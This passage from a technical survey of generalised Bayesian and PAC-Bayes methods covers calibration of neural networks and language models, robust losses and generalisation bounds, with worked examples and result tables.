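*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) studies the objective that scores the full mixture, for any proper scoring rule and without restricting q to a convenient family. For example, suppose 52 of 100 tosses land heads and the models' probabilities of heads are again 0.1 and 0.9, with equal prior weights. Ordinary Bayes gives the 0.9 model odds of 6,561 to 1 and predicts heads with probability 0.90. With log-loss and β = n, the new objective gives a prediction of 0.52.

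Their main theorem lets β grow roughly like √n and compares the result with the Gibbs posterior that uses the same scoring rule:

- If one model is correct, the two methods' predictions differ in quality by an amount that normally shrinks like (ln n)/√n.
- If some mixture beats every single model, the new method predicts strictly better once n is large enough.
- If some mixture matches the source exactly, the predictions converge to the true distribution.

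With log-loss, if some mixture of the models matches the true distribution, a prediction set to which the learned mixture assigns 95% probability provably contains the next outcome with a probability that tends to 95%. This holds even if the analyst chose the set after seeing the data. Without a matching mixture, the predictions are generally not calibrated. For example, if a coin lands heads 95% of the time and the models give heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, no mixture of them can give heads a probability above 0.9.

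However, the new posterior has no explicit formula, and its updates are not coherent. McLatchie and colleagues compute it with a form of Langevin dynamics, which moves many models at once. The martingale posterior also dispenses with a likelihood, but it does not avoid the original problem. On data from 5,988 golf putts, McLatchie and colleagues found that it concentrated on a single curve, just as the Bayesian posterior did.

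*Soft Specialists* (2026) develops a related objective for the later training stages of large language models. This objective is also non-linear in q, so it falls outside the generalised Bayesian framework.

### Outliers

An objective that scores the mixture can be too accommodating. If one training point is faulty, q can set aside a few models to explain it, and the mixture will then predict more such points. Zecchin, Park and colleagues, in *Robust PACm*, deal with this by replacing −ln x in the multi-sample objective with

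(1 − x^(1−t))/(1 − t),

where t lies between 0 and 1. This becomes log-loss as t approaches 1. For smaller t, the loss can never exceed 1/(1 − t), so no single point can dominate.

An illustrative example uses five data points, one of them an outlier, and a model that is too simple. Error is measured by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Ordinary Bayes has an error of 0.59. Scoring a mixture of ten models with log-loss reduces it to 0.35, and setting t = 0.5 reduces it to 0.19. For small image classifiers trained with 30% of the labels corrupted, suitable values of t also gave better accuracy and much lower calibration error than ordinary ensembles.

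Choosing t is a compromise because the loss is not proper when t is below 1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough mixture, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is the true distribution raised to the power 1/t and rescaled. At t = 0.7, an event with a true probability of 0.8 is assigned 0.88. At t = 0, the loss is one minus the probability assigned to what happened, the rule that encourages a forecaster to claim certainty even when unsure.

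This overconfidence can be useful when the training labels are noisy. If 30% of labels are replaced at random among ten classes, an image with an obvious class has the right label 73% of the time. A proper loss would give a prediction of 0.73, whereas t = 0.7 gives 0.91, which is better for clean test images. On clean training data, the same t would make predictions too confident, so the analyst has to choose t to suit the expected contamination.

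### Bounds on calibration error

All of these methods control calibration indirectly, through log-loss or another score. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2024) bounds the expected calibration error itself. This error depends on how many points share a bin and on the average within each bin. The usual proof does not apply because it requires an average of separate losses for each data point.

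They rewrite the error as a sum over B equally wide bins of the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each bin's share of the data. An absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so B bins allow 2ᴮ combinations of signs. Covering them all adds B ln 2 nats. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all q at once,

E_q[gap] ≤ (KL(q‖p) + B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/β + 4β/n,

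where the gap is the absolute difference between a model's calibration error on the training data and its expected error on a test set of the same size. With ten bins, a KL divergence of 20 nats, δ = 0.05 and the best β, the limit is 0.69 for 1,000 data points and 0.022 for a million. The second figure is useful, and it does not require knowledge of the irreducible entropy. However, the analyst has to add it to the training calibration error, which may be large.

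Binning also hides some miscalibration. To account for this, Fujisawa and Futami assume that the true frequency changes by at most L times any change in confidence. The difference between the binned training error and the true calibration error then has a limit of the same kind, but with 2β/n instead of 4β/n and an extra term, (1 + L)/B. Using more bins reduces this term but increases B ln 2. The best number of bins is of the order of the cube root of n, or roughly ten for 1,000 points and 100 for a million.

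At this number of bins, the error of the estimate shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), apart from a logarithm, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. With 1,000 points, the estimate can be off by around 0.1, which is larger than many of the improvements papers report. Checking the probabilities of all classes together takes much more data. With ten classes, the corresponding rate is 1/n^(1/12), so halving the error takes about 4,096 times as much.

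These bounds apply to individual models drawn from q. They do not necessarily hold for the mixture prediction, because a mixture of calibrated forecasters can be miscalibrated, as in the rain example.

Fujisawa and Futami also use their bound to correct the probabilities of a trained network. They keep the network fixed and fit a small correction to separate data. The small correction keeps the KL divergence low, and the separate data let the prior depend on the original training data. Because the calibration error is not smooth enough to minimise directly, they minimise the Brier score plus α KL(q‖p)/n. This is information risk minimisation with a different loss and β = n/α.

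The Brier score is never smaller than the square of the expected calibration error. They justify using it with a stronger claim, that it is never smaller than the calibration error itself, which is false. For example, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.99 to events that always happen has a calibration error of 0.01 but a Brier score, summed over both classes, of 0.0002. The correct inequality still supports the method, but less strongly. In their experiments, the method usually improved on an earlier Bayesian correction but did not consistently beat temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant.

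### Calibrated predictions and credible regions

A method can make calibrated predictions without its credible regions having correct coverage, and the reverse is also possible. Calibration concerns outcomes, such as the next toss of a coin, whereas coverage concerns θ. Coverage is correct if regions with 95% of the posterior weight contain the best θ in 95% of datasets.

For example, the 100 measurements from the section on choosing λ have a true standard deviation of 2, but the model assumes 1. The table shows how often a 95% region contains the true mean and how often a 95% prediction interval contains the next measurement.

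| λ | Posterior standard deviation of the mean | Regions that contain the true mean | Intervals that contain the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.0033 | 1.73 | Almost 100% | 95% |

No value of λ gets both right. The prediction intervals are correct only when extra spread in the posterior makes up for the missing noise.

Objectives that score the mixture produce the same kind of spread by design. McLatchie and colleagues describe a model's weight as reflecting the share of the data that it explains best, and they interpret the lasting spread as uncertainty due to misspecification. For the fair coin with the models 0.1 and 0.9, only a better set of models can remove this spread, however many tosses are observed. The equal mixture has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the two models have an average entropy of 0.325 nats, so the usual calculation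 wrongly attributes the difference of 0.368 nats to ignorance that more data would remove.

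## How is it applied to neural networks, and does calibration improve?

Computing the Gibbs posterior for three models took three exponentials, one for each model. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 11 million models, too many to evaluate one by one. Drawing networks from the prior and weighting them by exp(−βL_D) doesn't help, because almost every draw does no better than guessing. If the networks that fit the data make up a fraction e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the prior, finding one takes about e¹⁰⁰⁰ draws.

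The posterior also has an enormous number of peaks. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions, so a layer of 64 units gives every solution about 10⁸⁹ exact copies. Practical methods therefore describe the posterior around one solution, sample from part of it, or restrict it to a small set of weights.

### A bell curve for every weight

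The most direct method gives each weight an independent bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and adjusts both by gradient descent on the objective. Huang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, write out the procedure. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation s_p, one training step is:

1. Pick a small batch of training data and, for each weight, draw a standard normal number ε.
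2. Set the weight to θ = μ + sε.
3. Compute the slope g of the average loss on the batch at θ, as in ordinary training.
4. With step size η, update

μ ← μ − η[g + μ/(βs_p²)]

ln s ← ln s − η[gsε + (s²/s_p² − 1)/β].

Suppose μ = 0.5, s = 0.1, s_p = 1, β = 100 and η = 0.1. If ε is 1.2, the network runs with θ = 0.62. If the slope there is 0.3, the mean moves to 0.4695 and the standard deviation to 0.0997.

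The loss narrows the bell curve, because a wide one often lands on bad weights, while the KL penalty widens it towards the prior. The two balance when

s² = 1/(βH + 1/s_p²),

where H is the average curvature of the training loss in that weight. With β = 100, s_p = 1 and H = 1, this gives s = 0.0995. If the data tell us nothing about a weight, H is zero and the weight keeps the full width of the prior.

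Plain gradient descent on this objective has long worked poorly for large networks, partly because the random draws make the slopes noisy. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) presents an optimiser called IVON, which sets s directly from the balance equation, using a running estimate of H computed from g(θ − μ)/s². It also divides each step of the mean by the estimated curvature plus 1/(βs_p²), so it takes shorter steps where the loss is steeply curved. IVON needs no second derivatives, and training takes nearly the same amount of computation as with Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks.

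IVON minimises the objective of information risk minimisation, normally with β = n, but only over distributions that give each weight an independent Gaussian, so it cannot represent correlations between weights or more than one peak.

### Langevin sampling and the Laplace approximation

Langevin sampling doesn't assume the posterior has a particular shape. It takes the noisy downhill steps described earlier, discards the first ones (the burn-in), and keeps some of the later settings as draws from the posterior. Simeone and Romano note that the draws approach the posterior only as the number of steps grows and the step size shrinks to zero.

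A finite step size η gives the draws the wrong variance. For a quadratic loss with curvature H and a flat prior, the variance should be 1/(βH) but is 1/(βH(1 − ηH/2)). This is about 5% too large at ηH = 0.1 and twice the correct value at ηH = 1. Computing gradients from small batches adds more noise.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo removes this bias but requires a great deal of computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the loss surface and follows the particle for many steps, each of which uses the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated path.

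The Laplace approximation, in contrast, starts from a trained network. It measures the curvature of the loss at the trained weights and fits a bell curve there, with the variance given by the balance equation above. For several weights, H becomes a matrix, which also captures correlations between them.

The Laplace approximation can be inaccurate, as it is for the coin with four heads in five tosses. With a uniform prior on θ and β = 5, the posterior peaks at 0.8 and the curvature is 6.25, so the approximation is a bell curve with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.18. It predicts heads with probability 0.8, whereas the exact posterior predicts 0.714. It also assigns 13% probability to values of θ above 1, which are impossible.

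For ResNet-18, the curvature matrix would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and fill nearly 500 terabytes. Analysts therefore keep only its diagonal or some blocks, or apply the method only to the last layer.

Another difficulty is that different weights can produce the same predictions. Suppose a network's output is a × b × x, and the best fit has a = b = 1. Near that point, raising a and lowering b by the same small amount barely changes the product, so the measured curvature in that direction is zero and the approximation lets the weights vary as widely as the prior does. But a draw such as a = 2, b = 0 gives an output of zero, which fits the data badly. The linearised Laplace approximation avoids this by replacing ab with a + b − 1, which is close to ab near the best fit and stays at 1 when a rises and b falls by the same amount.

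### Distributions over a few added weights

Even a diagonal bell curve doubles the number of values to store, which takes a lot of memory for a large language model. One solution uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adapt a pretrained model to a new task. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

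If θ denotes only the added weights, the objective and the Gibbs posterior keep the same form. The distribution over θ then represents uncertainty only about how to adapt the model, because everything the model learned in pretraining is held fixed.

Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the added weights in the ordinary way and then fits a Laplace approximation to them. This approximates an ordinary Bayesian posterior but does not minimise the objective over q. BLoB, which Yibin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises that objective by training the means and variances together on the average loss plus a weighted KL penalty. Its q is a bell curve over A and a single value for each entry of B.

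Both groups tested their methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using multiple-choice questions, and reported lower calibration error than with ordinary fine-tuning. Also in 2024, Bai Cong and colleagues trained LoRA weights for the same model with IVON. They reported that accuracy improved by 2.8% and expected calibration error by 4.6% compared with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

More recent methods reduce the overhead further. ScalaBL (2025) puts the distribution on a few numbers inside each LoRA update, which adds only about 1,000 parameters to the whole model. Training-Free Bayesianization starts with trained LoRA weights and searches for the widest bell curve around them that keeps performance acceptable. Like the objective, it trades fit against spread, but it does not train q by gradient descent.

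Multiple-choice tests suit the usual calibration measures because each question has a short list of possible answers. These tests don't show whether a model's confidence in a long written answer is calibrated.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on ratings of its answers, uses a formula of the same form. As Simeone and Romano explain, q is the model's distribution over texts, p is the pretrained model's distribution, and the loss is minus the reward. The KL penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward. Training produces one set of weights, so there is no mixture of models to average over.

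### Tests with very little data

Osvaldo Simeone and colleagues at King's College London have tested the method on radio receivers, which must often learn from a few examples. In one common scheme, the transmitter sends one of 16 symbols, each a point in a plane. The channel rotates and weakens the signal, imperfect hardware distorts it, and noise blurs it. To help the receiver adapt, the transmitter first sends a few symbols known in advance, called pilots.

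In *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Reliable and Efficient AI-Based Demodulation*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2021) trained a network with about 1,800 weights on only eight pilots. Since these cover half of the symbols, a network trained from scratch gets at least half of its decisions wrong. They therefore learned the prior from earlier transmissions, choosing the one that gave the lowest loss on further symbols after a few training steps. This is legitimate because the prior is still fixed before the new pilots arrive.

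For each new transmission, the receiver took gradient steps on the objective with the KL term multiplied by 0.1, so λ = 10 and β = 80. The baseline was a non-Bayesian network that learned its starting weights from the same earlier transmissions. In simulations, the mixture of 100 Bayesian networks made slightly fewer errors and had a lower expected calibration error than the baseline, which was generally overconfident.

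This is fairly direct evidence for the method, because both receivers could learn from past transmissions. But calibration worsened for both as the number of past transmissions grew, which the study interprets as overfitting to those transmissions. The Bayesian receiver also has to run 100 networks instead of one for each symbol.

Another radio study found that such probabilities can be unreliable. In *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) used Langevin sampling, which approximates the Gibbs posterior, to obtain 20 networks for each transmission. They averaged the networks' probabilities and formed the smallest set of symbols with a total probability of at least 90%. With few pilots, these sets contained the true symbol less than 90% of the time, as did sets from standard training.

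Conformal prediction solves this problem by checking the model on held-out data. Suppose the receiver holds out 19 pilots and records the log-loss of each. It takes the 18th smallest value, say 1.6, and its prediction set includes every symbol whose log-loss is no higher, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. If the new data point comes from the same source as the pilots, its loss is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the set contains the true symbol at least 90% of the time on average, however badly calibrated the model is.

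The Bayesian networks were still useful, because conformal prediction sets based on them were generally smaller than those based on standard training. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort method" whose reliability is only empirical, and contrasts it with the guaranteed coverage of conformal prediction. That guarantee is less useful when the model is poor, because the sets are then too large to be informative.

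### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Huang, Park and Simeone tried to improve calibration more directly by adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. The penalty compares the average confidence of wrong predictions with the average of one minus confidence for correct ones, mainly among predictions with similar confidence. Overconfidence raises the first average and lowers the second.

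However, this penalty can be positive even for a calibrated classifier. If all predictions have confidence 0.9 and 90% are right, the two averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.8. Part of its effect is therefore to lower confidence generally, which helps networks that start out overconfident.

The new objective's exact minimiser is still a Gibbs posterior, with the penalty added to the training loss, but the usual PAC-Bayes bounds don't apply, for the same reason that they don't apply to the expected calibration error. The objective also penalises individual networks, although the prediction comes from their mixture.

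The study's plain Bayesian baseline does minimise the original objective, over independent bell curves. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages sorted by topic, this baseline used λ = 10 and had a lower expected calibration error than standard training. The penalty reduced the error for both methods with little effect on accuracy, and the Bayesian version's error ended more than 2% below that of the non-Bayesian version.

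The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10, but that experiment is weaker evidence about the objective. It used λ = 100,000 and a prior standard deviation of 0.001, so the best bell curves would be no wider than 0.001. The network also trained for only three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the widths could change little during training. The result may depend on their starting values as much as on the objective.

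*Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with a 40-layer network and a mixture of 20 draws. The Bayesian network was better calibrated than the standard one and slightly more accurate. Adding the penalty cut the expected calibration error by more than 20% for standard training and by half for the Bayesian network. This halving suggests that the KL term alone had left the Bayesian network considerably miscalibrated.

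### Near-exact posteriors

A poor result from any of these methods could be due to the approximation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) largely removed this doubt in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, they drew 720 versions of a 20-layer network from the ordinary Bayesian posterior (λ = 1), using about 70,000 steps for each. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data in ordinary training, or about 300,000 training runs of 200 passes each.

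Checks suggest that the predictions were close to those of the true posterior. Separate runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some weights differed between runs.

The comparison included deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained in the ordinary way from different random starting weights. This training has no KL penalty, so it does not minimise the objective. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews, the near-exact posterior had higher accuracy and lower log-loss than every rival. On the two image datasets, the rivals included an ensemble of 50 networks.

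Standard training had the highest expected calibration error. The other methods were about equally well calibrated, though the one using independent bell curves did especially well on CIFAR-100. Much more faithful sampling therefore improved predictions without clearly improving calibration further.

For some images, the probability of the correct class swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one draw to the next. Averaging is so important here because it can produce a mixture that isn't overconfident even though each network is.

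The predictions of deep ensembles were also closer to those of the near-exact posterior than the predictions of independent bell curves were. A method that doesn't minimise the objective can therefore approximate the posterior better than one that minimises it over a narrow family of distributions.

### Results at ordinary training cost

IVON provides the strongest evidence that the objective is practical for larger networks. Shen and colleagues used it to train image classifiers from scratch and compared them with classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for such networks. ImageNet contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version. "Means only" refers to a single network that uses the mean of each bell curve.

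| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard training | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| | IVON, means only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| | IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | Standard training | 61.4% | 1.811 | 0.138 |
| | IVON, means only | 62.4% | 1.776 | 0.150 |
| | IVON, 64 draws | 62.7% | 1.528 | 0.019 |
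| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard training | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| | IVON, means only | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| | IVON, 64 draws | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

Both log-loss and calibration improved in all three cases, so the lower calibration error didn't come from vaguer predictions. Most of the improvement came from averaging. On the two smaller datasets, the single network of means was worse calibrated than standard training, while the mixture had less than a fifth of standard training's calibration error. Training with IVON but using only the means saves time but loses this benefit. The full benefit requires 64 runs of the network per image, although fewer draws provide some of it.

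A second test on CIFAR-10 compared more methods. Bayes by Backprop uses plain gradient descent to minimise the same objective as IVON. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units and averages the resulting predictions, and SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights visited late in ordinary training.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
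| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Linearised Laplace, last layer | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Mixture of five IVON runs | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop was less accurate and worse calibrated than standard training. It has the same objective as IVON, so the objective alone is not enough to improve calibration, and how well it is optimised matters at least as much. Dropout is simpler than IVON and matched its calibration error, but its log-loss was higher.

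The ensemble beat a single IVON run on accuracy and log-loss but not on calibration error. It required five training runs but needs only five networks at prediction time. Combining five IVON runs gave the best accuracy and log-loss of all, but the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.029. Averaging forecasts that are already well calibrated makes them underconfident, which could explain the increase.

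Shen and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest version, with 773 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.6 on held-out text, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss per token, so the improvement is about 0.03 nats per token. Averaging over more than eight draws lowered perplexity further.

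Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model with 440 million parameters, and IVON was slightly more accurate than their own AdamW runs on most tasks. However, the model's original developers had published higher AdamW scores for several of these tasks, and Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores. The comparison did not measure calibration.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes the least computation of the alternatives and leaves training unchanged. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to 1. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by a constant T, which the analyst chooses to minimise log-loss on held-out data. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The order of the classes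 stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

This temperature is different from the 1/λ of cold posteriors, which affects the distribution over models. Temperature scaling adjusts the predictions of a trained model and doesn't minimise the information risk minimisation objective, although it can also be applied to a Bayesian mixture.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. For a related 110-layer network on the same data, Shen and colleagues report an error of 0.137 with standard training and 0.030 with IVON. The training procedures differed, so these results don't establish which method is better, but temperature scaling can achieve a similar reduction by fitting a single number.

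The CIFAR-10 table has no temperature-scaling baseline, so the practical value of IVON's calibration gain is uncertain. IVON also improved accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do, and it produces disagreement between models that can help identify unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling is a sensible first choice for someone who only wants calibrated probabilities on data like the training data.

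### Changed inputs

Calibration measured on familiar data may not hold when the data change. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. The near-exact posterior, which was best on clean images, was the worst of the methods they compared on the corrupted ones. When the corruption was severe, even a single network trained in the standard way had better accuracy and log-loss than the near-exact posterior.

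Several of the same researchers proposed an explanation in another paper that year. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. Its weight never affects the training loss, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Standard training with a penalty on large weights pushes this weight towards zero, but a draw from the posterior may give it any value the prior allows. The weight affects predictions only when a corrupted image makes the pixel bright.

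In a two-class model, suppose the other pixels give a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the useless pixel, which carries no information about the class, takes the value 5 and its weight has a standard normal prior, its contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 5. Averaging over this weight lowers the probability to about 0.65. A cautious prediction may be appropriate for a strange image, but here the caution comes from an arbitrary prior, and the noise can hide evidence in the other pixels.

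Lower temperatures made the predictions much more robust to noise in these experiments. This is further evidence that the default prior does not express useful beliefs about unfamiliar images.

Temperature scaling has a different weakness, because T is fitted to held-out data that resemble the training data. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that it lost much of its benefit as images became more corrupted, and that deep ensembles held up best among the methods they tested. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when new data come from a different source than the held-out data.

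A related test is whether a method can recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. One common measure is the chance that the method is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers, Shen and colleagues report 86.7% for standard training and 89.2% for IVON. SWAG reached 88.9%, so most of the benefit was not specific to IVON.

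In the same kind of test, Izmailov and colleagues found 88.1% for the near-exact posterior, 85.3% for a deep ensemble and 99.1% for a method designed to detect unfamiliar images. A posterior over weights can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it does so less well than the specialised method.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve the detection of unfamiliar images. In the CIFAR-100 experiments with the calibration penalty, the Bayesian network became better calibrated on familiar images but no better at detecting images from TinyImageNet. Training the networks to be uncertain about 6,000 unlabelled TinyImageNet images then raised the detection rate to nearly 100% on other images from the same collection. This is an easier test than detecting a kind of image the networks have never encountered.

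Combining this training with the calibration penalty reduced accuracy at a given detection rate. The study addressed this by adding a second network that rejects inputs for which the stated confidence is likely to be wrong. The combined method outperformed its counterpart without the calibration penalty on accuracy, calibration and detection, but only when it could leave at least half of the familiar images unclassified.

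## How tight are the bounds for neural networks?

A bound on the error rate is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two. Some papers call a bound vacuous only if it is 100% or more, so a bound they call "non-vacuous" may still be no better than guessing.

### Why a simple prior fails

Suppose we train ResNet-18, with its 11 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If networks drawn from q make no training errors, the kl bound is 1 − exp(−KL(q‖p)/n), apart from a small correction. The bound is below 90% only if the KL divergence is below 115,000 nats, or about 0.01 nats per weight.

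Independent bell curves for the weights easily exceed this budget. Narrowing each curve to a tenth of its prior width adds 1.8 nats per weight, or 20 million nats in total, even if the centres of the curves don't move. To stay within the budget, each curve has to keep about 90% of its prior width.

A narrower prior would help only if the analyst knew roughly where the weights would end up. Trained networks tolerate little noise. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67% after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added to its weights. If the prior is only slightly wider than that noise, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and each weight ends up 0.01 from the prior's centre, the shift alone adds 4.5 million nats.

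### Image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for modern neural networks in 2017. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and merged the ten digits into two classes. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then adjusted a Gaussian distribution over each weight to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.

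They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights. Ujváry (2023), in *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, explains why they did not centre it on zero. A prior centred on zero gives equal weight to all copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units. A q that covers all the copies would be closer to this prior than one that covers a single copy, but there are too many copies for q to cover. Centring the prior on random weights breaks the symmetry, so the copies no longer get equal weight.

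María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached much tighter bounds in 2021 by learning the prior from part of the data. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues instead compressed the trained network.

Compression works because a short description can be evidence that a model is simple. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a way of writing models as strings of zeros and ones, and gives a model with a b-bit description a prior weight of at least 2⁻ᵇ. Putting all of q on that model then gives a KL divergence of at most b ln 2, or about 0.69b nats. Information risk minimisation restricted to such single models therefore means minimising the training loss plus 0.69b/β.

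The table gives approximate results from these studies, as Göring and colleagues and Ujváry report them.

| Study | Data | Approach | Test error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Prior centred on starting weights | 2.5% | 17% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | Prior fixed without data | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | Prior learned from part of the data | 1.4% | 2.3% |
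| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | Compression | 1% | 11.6% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Compression | Not listed | 58.2% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Compression | Not listed | 94.6% |

Both rows for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concern fully connected networks. Learning the prior lowered the test error as well as the limit, because q no longer had to stay close to a random network.

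### How much work does a learned prior do?

To learn a prior, the analyst trains a network on one part of the data, centres the prior on the trained weights and computes the bound on the remaining data. The KL divergence then measures only how far q moves after the first stage of training, and q can move very little.

Lotfi and colleagues object that this hides most of the learning inside the prior. Suppose we learn the prior from half of MNIST and set q equal to it, so the KL divergence is zero. If networks drawn from q misclassify 1.4% of the other 30,000 images, the kl bound is 1.7%. An ordinary held-out test on the same images gives a slightly lower upper bound of 1.6%, without any PAC-Bayes theory. Lotfi and colleagues also found that simple held-out bounds on such a prior could compete with sophisticated PAC-Bayes bounds.

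The objection is convincing if the aim is to explain why networks generalise, because the bound does not explain why the network used for the prior did so well. The objection does not make the certificate less valid. A learned prior also has an advantage over a held-out test, because the second part of the data can still improve q while certifying it. The size of this advantage depends on how much the model still has to learn at that stage.

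### Language models

Lotfi and colleagues extended compression-based bounds to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated each training document as one data point and combined low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with training in a random low-dimensional subspace. The bounds were non-vacuous for models with over 800 million parameters, but only when both techniques were used. Larger models had better bounds because their representations of the data were more compressed.

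The follow-up *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) describes serious weaknesses in these bounds. They count documents, which are far fewer than the words in a training set, so they required extreme compression, and models compressed that far wrote ungrammatical text. The follow-up instead counts each token as a data point, which extended non-vacuous bounds to models with 70 billion parameters. Successive tokens are not independent, so the proof uses inequalities for sequences in which each outcome may depend on earlier ones. The guarantee covers newly sampled next tokens after contexts from the training text, which is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

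Counting tokens also helps explain why larger models need not have larger generalisation gaps. Under a common rule for using computing power efficiently, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits to store, the model's description length is about 0.14 nats per training token, whatever the model's size. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the gap that also depends on the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the parameters. Both fall as models grow, so the bound shrinks.

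The tightest recent results come from models that needed very little further training. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five existing classifiers that judge whether another model's answer is safe. Their method, LoRA-GT, learns only one to four numbers per layer, rounds them to a few bits, and uses one scaling factor for the whole model.

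For a judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the smallest version has 64 bits of weights and a 16-bit scaling factor. Encoding the description's length adds 11 bits, so the KL divergence is about 63 nats. With 792 training examples, a training error of 15% and δ = 0.05, the kl bound on the error is about 34%. Ordinary LoRA needs at least 800,000 bits. Even with 300,000 examples and no training errors, its bound would be 84%, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing on a two-class task.

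The next table shows the results for the largest Qwen3Guard judge.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error | Limit on error | Test Brier score | Limit on Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 0.132 | 0.320 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 0.110 | 0.236 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 0.118 | 0.148 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 0.131 | 0.138 |

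On BeaverTails, the bound on the error rate is within one percentage point of the test error. On Egida, the bound on the Brier score is above 0.25, the score a judge would get by always predicting 50%, so it doesn't guarantee better performance than guessing.

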